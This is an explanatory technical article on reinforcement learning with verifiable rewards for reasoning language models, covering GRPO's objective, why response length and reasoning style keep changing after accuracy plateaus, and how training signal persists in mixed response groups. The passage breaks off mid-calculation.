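# Why response length and reasoning style keep changing after accuracy levels off in language-model reinforcement learning

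## How does reinforcement learning train a reasoning model, and what counts as a plateau?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises. The model writes an attempt, the program checks the final answer, and training raises the probability of attempts like those with correct answers. Developers use RLVR to make reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (their working) before the final answer.

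Accuracy in such a run often rises for a while and then levels off, but the responses may keep changing. They may get longer or shorter, a second language may appear in the reasoning, phrases such as "wait" may become more common, and the layout may change. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw responses keep getting longer after gains in reward had slowed. A reward for correct final answers does not depend directly on any of these features, so the changes need explaining.

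DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025, made growing responses famous. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The average length of its responses to training problems also rose steadily. They also describe a sudden increase in the word "wait" and chains of thought that mixed English with Chinese. Researchers disagree about how much of the added length reflects better reasoning.

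### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from its current probabilities, so it writes different responses to the same problem on different tries, and training uses those differences.

According to the technical report on the run, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 responses to each, or 512 in all. The 16 responses to one problem form a group. Any response that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens was truncated, meaning it was cut off there. A truncated response usually counts as wrong because it has no final answer.

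A program then scored each response. For mathematics, it compared the answer with the reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek added an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The reward had no term for length, language or the content of the reasoning.

Next comes the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse a response scored than the rest of its group. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes it as

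$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct and only correctness counts. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87. A group like these, with both correct and incorrect responses, is a mixed group. In a unanimous group every response earns the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one response to another.

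Finally, the update changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response digresses for a page before reaching the right answer, the update reinforces the digression along with the step that solved the problem.

### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek introduced GRPO a year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The quantity that training tries to maximise is

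$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

where the clipped term is

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response, $L_i$ is its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older copy that generated the responses. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and the groups of responses sampled for them. Training minimises the loss, which is this objective with its sign reversed.

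The factor $1/L_i$ divides a response's contribution by its number of tokens, a step called length normalisation. A response of 5,000 tokens then has the same total weight as a 500-token response with the same advantage, so each of its tokens has a tenth of the weight. This factor affects how long responses become, but a printed formula does not always show whether the code applies it. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and has no such division, while Liu and colleagues found five open-source training programs that divide by response length although the formula they implement does not.

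The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. It starts at 1 and drifts because developers generate many responses at once and then make several updates from them. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had changed slightly since generating them.

Clipping limits the drift by dropping a token from the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio has passed $1+\varepsilon$, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$ (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a correct response that began with a probability of 0.10 gets no further push from that response once its probability passes 0.12. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low $\varepsilon$ discards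 the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. At that setting the lower bound is $-9$, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, so clipping stops only increases beyond elevenfold.

The last term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the same model, and GRPO estimates it for each token as

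$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

The penalty is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, R1-Zero used 0.001, and Liu and colleagues used zero. They reason that the penalty mainly serves to keep a policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which isn't a concern with a rule-based checker. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step stretch far more than drift over the full 10,400-step run. With settings like these, little keeps the model's style close to where it started.

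Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partly written response. It uses those predictions to compute each token's advantage. In language-model training, PPO also commonly subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may discourage long responses because the penalty accumulates.

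### Three curves that can flatten

Claims that accuracy has levelled off may refer to any of three measurements. One is training reward, the average score of the responses the model writes during training. If developers add a format reward, training reward can rise from better formatting alone while the share of correct training answers stays flat.

Test accuracy on one sample, or pass@1, is the chance that a single response to a held-out problem is correct. Evaluators usually estimate it from several responses:

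$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th response is correct and 0 if not. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 64 responses per AIME problem for its final evaluation, because always taking the most probable token led to more repetition and to results that varied a good deal between saved versions of the model.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Liu and colleagues measured pass@8 on base models before any reinforcement learning, to see whether they ever reached a right answer. If a model never does, reinforcement learning has no correct responses to reinforce.

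Pass@1 can stay the same while pass@k falls. Suppose a policy solves each of ten test problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its expected pass@8 is 99.6%. If further training leaves it solving five of the problems every time and the other five never, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@8 has fallen to 50%.

Training reward and test performance can also move in opposite directions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, declined. That run used a learned model of helpfulness instead of an answer checker, so it doesn't show how common this divergence is in RLVR.

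Even a single accuracy curve may combine problems that improve at different rates. On the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on difficulty levels 1 to 3 and stayed there. Over the same training, it rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. A plateau can also be based on very few problems. The 500-problem test set has only 43 at level 1, and R1-Zero still got one or two of them wrong.

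An accuracy ceiling may also be an artifact of the token limit. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped, so the earlier limit was probably at least part of what had held the scores down.

### What changes, and how researchers count it

Length is the number of tokens in a response, averaged over many responses, so it depends on which responses are included. The well-known pair of R1-Zero charts shows accuracy on AIME problems but length on training problems, so the two curves are based on different questions. Incorrect responses can also be longer than correct ones. On 500 MATH problems, leaving out truncated responses, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct responses averaged about 4,965 characters and its incorrect ones about 8,206. The base model's averaged about 621 and 1,039. A change in the proportion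 of incorrect responses can therefore change the average length even if correct and incorrect responses each stay the same length.

For language mixing the usual figure is the language share:

$$\text{language share}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek used this fraction as an extra reward when it trained R1, and it works equally well as a measurement. It does not distinguish an English text containing a single Chinese paragraph from one with Chinese words scattered throughout.

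Self-checking is harder to count. For *DeepSeek-R1*, three people chose ten reflection words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek raised the token limit. A raw count also rises when responses merely get longer, so it doesn't show whether these words became more frequent per thousand tokens.

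Several of these words have ordinary uses that involve no checking. Liu and colleagues therefore used a narrower list, with terms such as "recheck" and "double-check", and had a second language model judge each response. They counted a case only when the two methods agreed. Both methods made mistakes. In one response, "check again" described a procedure for trying successive numbers, and the keyword search flagged it as reflection. The judging model made a similar mistake with a response that was only working down through the multiples of 4.

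Format patterns include the tags around the reasoning, the box around a final answer, headings, lists, and program code in place of prose. Researchers report the share of responses that match a given pattern. For instance, the classification by Liu and colleagues has a separate category for responses that contain only Python code.

### Three kinds of cause

Any of these changes can come about in three ways.

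- A reward-driven change spreads because responses with the feature are correct more often as a result of it. If trying a second method rescues some wrong answers, responses that try one will earn more reward, and training will make the habit more common.
- A loss-driven change comes from how the loss weights responses or tokens, whether or not the feature helps accuracy. Length normalisation and clipping are both possible sources.
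- A side effect neither earns reward nor is favoured by the loss. It accompanies some other learned change, or it begins as sampling noise.

The words "as a result of it" matter in the first definition because GRPO does not distinguish features that help from features that happen to be present. If three of the four correct responses in a group open with a heading, and few of the incorrect ones do, the update makes headings more likely, even if they contributed nothing. Over many groups, these chance associations should mostly cancel out. A feature that reliably accompanies good reasoning without contributing to it will not. Both cases are side effects, although on a chart they may look just like something the reward has selected.

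A correlation between a feature and correct answers is weak evidence that the reward causes the feature. Adding or removing the feature on the same problems and measuring whether accuracy changes gives better evidence. To test whether the loss causes a change, researchers can keep the reward fixed, alter the loss weighting and train again. Features that developers reward directly, such as R1-Zero's reasoning tags, are a simpler case.

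A single change may have several causes, and their relative importance may shift during a run. Responses could grow longer at first because the extra reasoning solves more problems, then keep growing because of how the loss is weighted, even after the extra reasoning stops helping. The number of reflection words could rise partly because some checks catch errors and partly because longer responses have more room for them.

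## What changes in training runs after accuracy levels off?

Most of the evidence about training after accuracy levels off comes from runs that researchers set up for other purposes. Of twelve works with relevant results, only an informal study by Wu (2025) is about the plateau itself, and even Wu started with ordinary training runs and examined the responses only after the scores had flattened. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed a model long after its training accuracy had saturated, but their main question was how few training problems a model needs. Two of the other ten works are about response length itself, and the rest include plots of it but are about something else.

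Response length changes differently across runs. Liu and colleagues saw responses grow under GRPO as gains in reward slowed, while Wu saw them shrink. In other runs, length falls and then rises, or levels off long before accuracy does.

### Shorter endings after the scores stop rising

Wu trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on MATH12k, a set of competition problems. Each run made one pass through the set in 93 steps, with four responses per problem and a limit of 1,500 tokens. A response earned a reward of 1 if it gave the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Wu first tried three ways of computing the advantage: GRPO, RLOO (which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group) and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method.

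In all three runs, the average score, pass@4 and the score on MATH500 (a test set of 500 problems) stopped rising before step 30. They only fluctuated for the remaining 60 or so steps. Each run went through the problems once, so repeated training on the same problems could not have inflated the training score.

Wu then noticed that some responses continued after giving the answer, often with irrelevant material. Wu counted the tokens after the boxed answer and called this count "verbose length". Verbose length kept falling after the scores had flattened, although no term in the reward penalised length. Most of the excess came from a small proportion of extremely long responses, which became rarer as training went on. Responses containing program code tended to run on longer than others, and code also became less common.

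Text that comes after an answer can't have helped the model find it, so this is an unusually clear example of a change in style. The cause is unclear. Trailing text might lower the reward if the model goes on to box a second, wrong answer and the checker reads that one. Or it might be harmless but more common in responses that are wrong for other reasons, so that training removes it as a side effect. Cutting the trailing text from finished responses and scoring them again would help distinguish these explanations. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, is an unlikely cause because Wu averaged the loss over all the tokens in a small batch.

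The study is small, with one model, short responses, and runs of less than two and a half hours on two graphics processors. The test has only 500 problems, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and a slow gain of one or two points after step 30 could easily go unnoticed. Verbose length is undefined for a response with no boxed answer, so the average leaves out any response that reached the token limit before answering. If more of those responses began to reach an answer, the average would be taken over a different set of responses.

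### One training problem, then 1,209

Wang, Yang and colleagues continued training much further past saturation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on a single problem, which they copied 128 times to fill a batch. The model wrote eight responses to each copy, or 1,024 attempts at the problem per step.

The problem asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the reference answer is 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. It could already do most of the reasoning, so a large part of what it could learn from the reward on this problem was to reproduce the reference answer's rounding error.

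Training accuracy reached its ceiling before step 100, but average test accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a second run, trained on a single geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this continued rise in test accuracy "post-saturation generalization". Only accuracy on the training problem leveled off, so a chart of training accuracy would not have shown these gains.

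By step 500, the model had settled on one way of solving the sail problem. Around step 1,300, its responses became much longer and more varied. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are, rose at the same time. In the geometry run, the same jump came at about step 1,700. By step 1,860, after well over a million attempts at the sail problem, the model's reasoning on it had turned into long strings of English fragments, Chinese and Cyrillic characters, and programming terms, with the correct calculation mixed in.

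Its responses to test problems stayed readable. At step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH500, and it solved one cubic equation by the rational root theorem, a method it had not used on that equation at step 1,300. The words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more frequent in its test responses over the later part of training. Because a model can write gibberish on its training problem while still writing readable solutions to test problems, samples of training output are a poor guide to how it will write in use.

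Besides the correctness reward, this model's loss included an entropy bonus, a term that favours more varied token choices whether or not the answer is right. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed it, test accuracy improved little after about step 150. Restoring it added 2.3 points to the benchmark average, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8. The bonus is also a plausible cause of the degeneration, because it continues to affect training when nearly every response is correct and comparing responses within a group provides almost no training signal.

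In another variant, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained with the entropy bonus alone and no reward for correct answers. MATH500 accuracy still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. Such a large gain suggests that the starting model had easily fixed faults. For example, its first response to the cubic equation repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. The researchers attribute much of the improvement from some training problems to corrected formatting, but they found that the sail problem brought clear gains beyond that.

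A comparison run used the same model and pipeline but trained on 1,209 problems. In this run, test accuracy levelled off, with no significant improvement after step 1,000, while training accuracy had still not saturated after step 2,000. Responses became shorter, and the three reflection words became slightly less common. Changing the training problems, with the same model and loss, was enough to reverse the trends in both response length and self-checking.

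*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar reversal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. The training method was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. Responses grew longer when the training data combined visual problems with text-only mathematics problems, but collapsed to short ones when the data contained only the visual problems.

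### Length and format turn while accuracy drifts

A third pattern appears in *Tina*, where Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) wanted to make reasoning models as cheaply as possible. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

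They repeated this with several public datasets and logged response length, the reward for correct answers and the reward for correct format. In most runs, the format reward peaked or became unstable at about the same time as length, which had been falling, reached a minimum and often began to rise. The accuracy reward on training problems showed no matching change and drifted or fluctuated gradually throughout.

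The saved model with the best test results usually came just before this turning point or close to it. In the run with the highest average, it came at step 450, about halfway through the data. Wang, Asilis and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the model the form of a good reasoning trace while leaving its knowledge mostly intact, and that further training on form stops helping and may do harm.

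Their logs fit that account but don't prove it. Two of their six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and each problem is scored on a single response, so one lucky answer raises the score on either benchmark by 3.3 points. Using such tests to choose the best of several saved versions favours those that happened to do well. The reward also included format, so the early rise in format needs no special explanation. The reversal in length is more interesting, because a later increase in length came without a clear gain in training accuracy.

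### A long run in which length settled first

The longest detailed run, from *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), started from the same small DeepSeek model and updated all its parameters for 4,380 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The settings stayed fixed throughout, with eight responses per problem and a limit of about 15,000 tokens. The run used GRPO with no KL penalty, entropy bonus or length penalty, and took about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

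Responses averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at the start, shrank to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed in that range for the rest of the run. But the mean reward kept climbing, from about −0.6 to about 0.4, with no long plateau. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, that would be a rise from 20% to 70% correct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58% over 4,000 steps.

Response length levelled off while accuracy continued to rise, the reverse of the pattern in Wu's runs. Length and accuracy don't have to level off at the same time, and style doesn't always drift in a long run. Entropy also stayed between about 1.2 and 1.4, with no lasting trend.

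Accuracy did plateau when He and colleagues changed the recipe. One variant penalised responses that came within about 4,000 tokens of the limit, which they expected to make the model concise sooner. Its AIME accuracy levelled off at about 50%, against 55% for the original recipe in the same comparison, and its entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. A second variant added a more lenient answer checker and levelled off at 45%. Responses in the original run had become several thousand tokens shorter without the penalty. He and colleagues think the penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored what worked, though they don't claim to have isolated the cause.

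Length and accuracy can also level off together. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000. The first limit forced the model to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy dropped and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Within 500 steps of the increase to 16,000, average length rose from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, and then both levelled off. Raising the limit again, to 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, had a similar effect.

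Part of the difference between runs probably comes from their starting response lengths. R1-Zero began with short responses that could easily get longer, while the model in *JustRL* had already learned to imitate very long ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with errors in the reward, also reports falling lengths for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Early in those runs, some responses were repetitive and used up the token limit before reaching an answer. Training can shorten such responses without reducing the model's reasoning.

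### How a few very long responses move the average

Wu's finding about the long tail applies to any chart of mean length. Suppose 95 of 100 responses stop 10 tokens after the boxed answer and five run on for 1,000 tokens. The mean is then about 60 tokens, and the five long responses account for 84% of the total. If four of those five shorten to 10 tokens, the mean falls by two thirds, to about 20, even though the other 96 responses are unchanged and the median is still 10.

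If only the longest responses get shorter, a chart of mean length alone would make the model look more concise in general. Plotting the median and a high percentile, such as the length that only 5% of responses exceed, would show that the change was confined to the longest responses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* plots the median, so a few extreme responses can't explain the decline in its runs.

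The token limit also affects the longest responses. In *PAEC* (2026), which tests a method for controlling entropy, the limit was 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of the responses reached it at the start of training. Truncated responses usually get no reward, so training makes such long attempts less likely even when the reward has no length term. *PAEC* warns that the limit may select against very long responses. The reward drives this change, but the change also depends on the limit the developers chose. With a higher limit, some of the truncated responses might have finished and been correct.

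Truncation also distorts the measured average length. With a 3,072-token limit, a response that would have run to 20,000 tokens is counted as 3,072, so the average is too low while many responses exceed the limit. If the model later solves the same problem in 3,000 tokens, it uses 17,000 fewer tokens, but the recorded length falls by only 72. Length curves should therefore be shown with the share of truncated responses. In *PAEC*, that share did not increase later in training, which is some evidence against runaway growth.

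*SortedRL* (2026) reports that long responses tend to score worse, partly because some are truncated at the length limit. Average response length can therefore fall while accuracy rises just because fewer responses hit the limit, even if shorter responses are not generally better.

### How the choice of problems moves the average

Average length also depends on which problems are in the batch. Let $w_d$ be the share of problems at difficulty level $d$, and let $L_d$ be the average length of responses to them. The change in the batch average $\bar L$ between an early step 1 and a later step 2 splits exactly into two parts:

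$$\bar L_2-\bar L_1=\sum_d w_{d,1}\,(L_{d,2}-L_{d,1})+\sum_d (w_{d,2}-w_{d,1})\,L_{d,2}$$

The first sum measures the change in how the model responds to problems of the same difficulty, and the second measures the effect of a change in the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose responses to easy problems take 1,000 tokens, responses to hard ones take 4,000, and the model never changes. If the share of easy problems in the batch falls from one half to one fifth, average length rises from 2,500 to 3,400 tokens. The first sum is zero, and the second accounts for the whole 900-token increase.

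Many training systems deliberately shift the mix this way, because groups of responses that all earn the same reward supply no advantage. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing problems when training DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 problems from MATH.

- Uniform sampling draws problems at random, so the mix stays roughly constant.
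- Dynamic sampling generates responses to a larger pool of problems and keeps only those with mixed groups.
- History resampling removes a problem from the training set once every response to it is correct.
- Dynamics-predictive sampling, their own method, uses past results to predict which problems will give mixed groups, and so avoids generating responses that it would then discard.

Responses in the training batches were consistently longer with dynamic sampling and the predictive method than with uniform sampling. As the model improves, all of its sampled responses to easy problems become correct, and both methods replace those problems with harder ones.

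In the 7B model with history resampling, response length rose sharply late in training. Mao and colleagues put this down to the removal rule. A strong model soon gets many easier problems entirely right, and the rule removes them permanently, even if the model would later make mistakes on them. The model often can't solve the problems that remain, and on those it tends to write until it approaches the token limit. They also report that accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in their mathematics runs with history resampling. Much of the extra length may have come from harder questions, so the length and accuracy curves alone don't show that the model began to ramble as its ability declined.

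They also tracked the average length of the problem statements, which can change only if the mix of problems changes, because the model doesn't write them. Statements were longer under all three selective methods than under uniform sampling, and their average length increased slightly during training. These measurements don't show how much of the growth in response length comes from the mix, because the runs also produced different models. With the 1.5B model, the predictive method finished with an average benchmark score of 52.1%, against 48.6% for uniform sampling, and the better model may also reason at greater length on any given problem.

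Developers sometimes change both the problems and the token limit during a run. According to *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, the team added harder problems and removed completely solved ones as training progressed. They also raised the maximum response length and the length at which a penalty began, which they said was to keep response length from stagnating. When response length rises in such a run, the increase is partly a result of the developers' decisions.

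The order in which a system processes responses can also affect the length curve. The scheduler in *SortedRL* groups responses by length to save computing time and keeps problems that need more reasoning in a buffer until later batches. This produces a repeating sequence of short, short and long batches, so two neighbouring points on the curve may differ widely even though the model has hardly changed between them.

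Researchers can remove the effect of a changing mix of problems by choosing a fixed set before training, having each saved version of the model answer all of them under the same token limit, and comparing response lengths on each problem. Separating correct from incorrect responses then shows whether a change in their proportions explains the trend. Some growth seems likely to remain, since *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds that responses tend to lengthen even on problems the model already solves.

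## Is there still a training signal when accuracy is flat?

Training can keep changing the model after accuracy levels off. The accuracy curve averages over many problems, but GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and compares them with one another. If a model gets 95% of its training answers right for hundreds of steps, some groups can still contain both correct and incorrect responses, and each of those groups changes the model's parameters.

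### The size of the update from one group

In a unanimous group every advantage is zero, so the comparison contributes nothing. For a mixed group, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the contribution exactly. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the rewards is

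$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each correct response then has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each incorrect one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Putting these into the GRPO update and collecting terms gives

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the correct responses more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average for the incorrect ones. The update favours whatever distinguishes the correct responses from the incorrect ones, and $\sigma$ scales it. The scaling for groups of eight is as follows.

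| Correct responses out of 8 | $\sigma$ | Share of full strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 97% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 87% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% |

A group with seven correct responses and one incorrect one therefore still produces an update at about two thirds of full strength. Because $\bar s_-$ comes from a single response, the update makes everything specific to that response less likely, including its length and layout. If developers drop the division by the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues propose, the multiplier becomes $\sigma^2$ and the same group produces an update at 44% of full strength.

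The identity follows from algebra, so it needs no experimental confirmation, but it describes only the first update after the model generates its responses and ignores clipping and the KL penalty. The total size of the update also depends on how much the correct and incorrect responses differ. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a related upper bound. Without a KL penalty, the gradient from one group is at most a constant times $\sigma$.

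Suppose the model has a 95% chance of solving each problem. The probability that a group of eight is mixed is

$$1-0.95^8-0.05^8\approx 0.34$$

About a third of groups still provide a signal, and most of those have exactly one incorrect response. The average $\sigma$ over all groups, counting unanimous ones as zero, is about 0.12. It is 0.46 for problems that the model solves half the time, so the signal at 95% accuracy is roughly a quarter as strong.

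This calculation uses the same chance of success for every problem. A model that always solves 95% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy but produces no mixed groups. With groups of eight and an average accuracy of 95%, at most 34% of groups would be mixed. Real problem sets lie between these extremes. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. With those success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, as would 17% of groups of 64.

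The share of training steps in which responses earn different rewards shrinks over a run but does not disappear. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 steps of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with eight responses per problem. The share of steps with no difference in reward rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, so nearly four in ten steps still had a training signal. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports a similar rise for models that operate phone apps.

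### Gains on some problems, losses on others

If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on half the problems and falls from 90% to 80% on the other half, the average stays at 75%. Changes like these can offset each other because all the problems share the model's parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the first-order effect of training on response $y$ to problem $x$ on the probability of response $y'$ to another problem $x'$:

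$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,K\,A(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the advantage, and $K$ is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. If $K$ is positive, making $y$ more likely also makes $y'$ more likely. If $K$ is negative, $y'$ becomes less likely, even if it is a correct answer. So a problem whose own groups are all unanimous still receives changes from every other problem in the batch, and those changes can affect both its accuracy and its style.

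In an extreme example from *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training of an eight-billion-parameter model on one problem raised its score on that problem from 11 correct out of 16 to 16 out of 16. Its score on a related family of problems, which it had already mastered, fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64. The model was trained on one problem at a time, which probably did more damage than a varied batch would.

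Ordinary runs also start failing problems they had solved. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a GRPO run solved about 500 problems at some point in 450 steps but got about 190 of them wrong at the end. A method that reviews mastered problems reduced that number to about 155 with similar coverage, which suggests that some of the loss was real forgetting. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that answers switched between correct and incorrect from one saved version of the model to the next.

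Counts of this kind exaggerate forgetting, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time will appear to learn and forget it by chance. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved 100 versions of a model over 500 steps of training on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. In total, 4,553 tasks were solved by at least three versions, while the last version solved 2,808. But if each version had an independent 5% chance of solving a particular task, the probability that at least three of the 100 would solve it is 88%, even with no learning or forgetting.

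In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this noise directly. They labelled a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, then checked whether repeated measurements selected the same problems. With 8 to 16 responses per problem, the selected sets overlapped by only 63–73%. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 responses per problem.

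*Arctic-SWE* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it averages over many attempts. Its training system for software-engineering agents retires tasks once the model has mastered them. The researchers scored the same retired tasks at steps 350 and 500, with 1,200 attempts in each of three collections. Mean reward fell by about 0.10 in all three, and the share of tasks that the model solved in all four attempts fell from about 87% to 70%. The training average covers only active tasks, so it could not show this decline.

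Part of the decline came from how the model wrote its output. In one collection, the number of attempts that ended in an invalid format or hit the length limit rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each received a reward of −1. If the extra 25 would otherwise have scored about as well as the rest, they explain roughly 40% of the decline.

Interference can also produce a plateau. *Ray Interference* (2019) described how, in earlier reinforcement learning, progress on some parts of a task stalls while the model learns others, then resumes. *POPE* (2026) observed the same pattern in a language model trained on an easy problem and an unrelated hard one. Reward on the easy problem improved while progress on the hard one stagnated.

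### How a feature spreads when the reward ignores it

The same reward differences can change any feature of the responses. Suppose training multiplied each response's probability by $\exp(\eta A)$ and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If $f$ is a feature, such as length or the presence of a self-check, its new average is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,e^{\eta A}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta A}]}$$

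and its rate of change at $\eta=0$ is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[f]}{d\eta}=\mathbb{E}[fA]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[A]=\operatorname{Cov}(f,A)$$

The feature becomes more common if responses that have it tend to have higher advantages, whatever the reason.

Take a group in which seven of eight responses are correct. Five responses contain a self-check, and the incorrect one does not. Using the raw reward as $A$, the covariance is

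$$\frac{5}{8}-\frac{5}{8}\times\frac{7}{8}\approx 0.078$$

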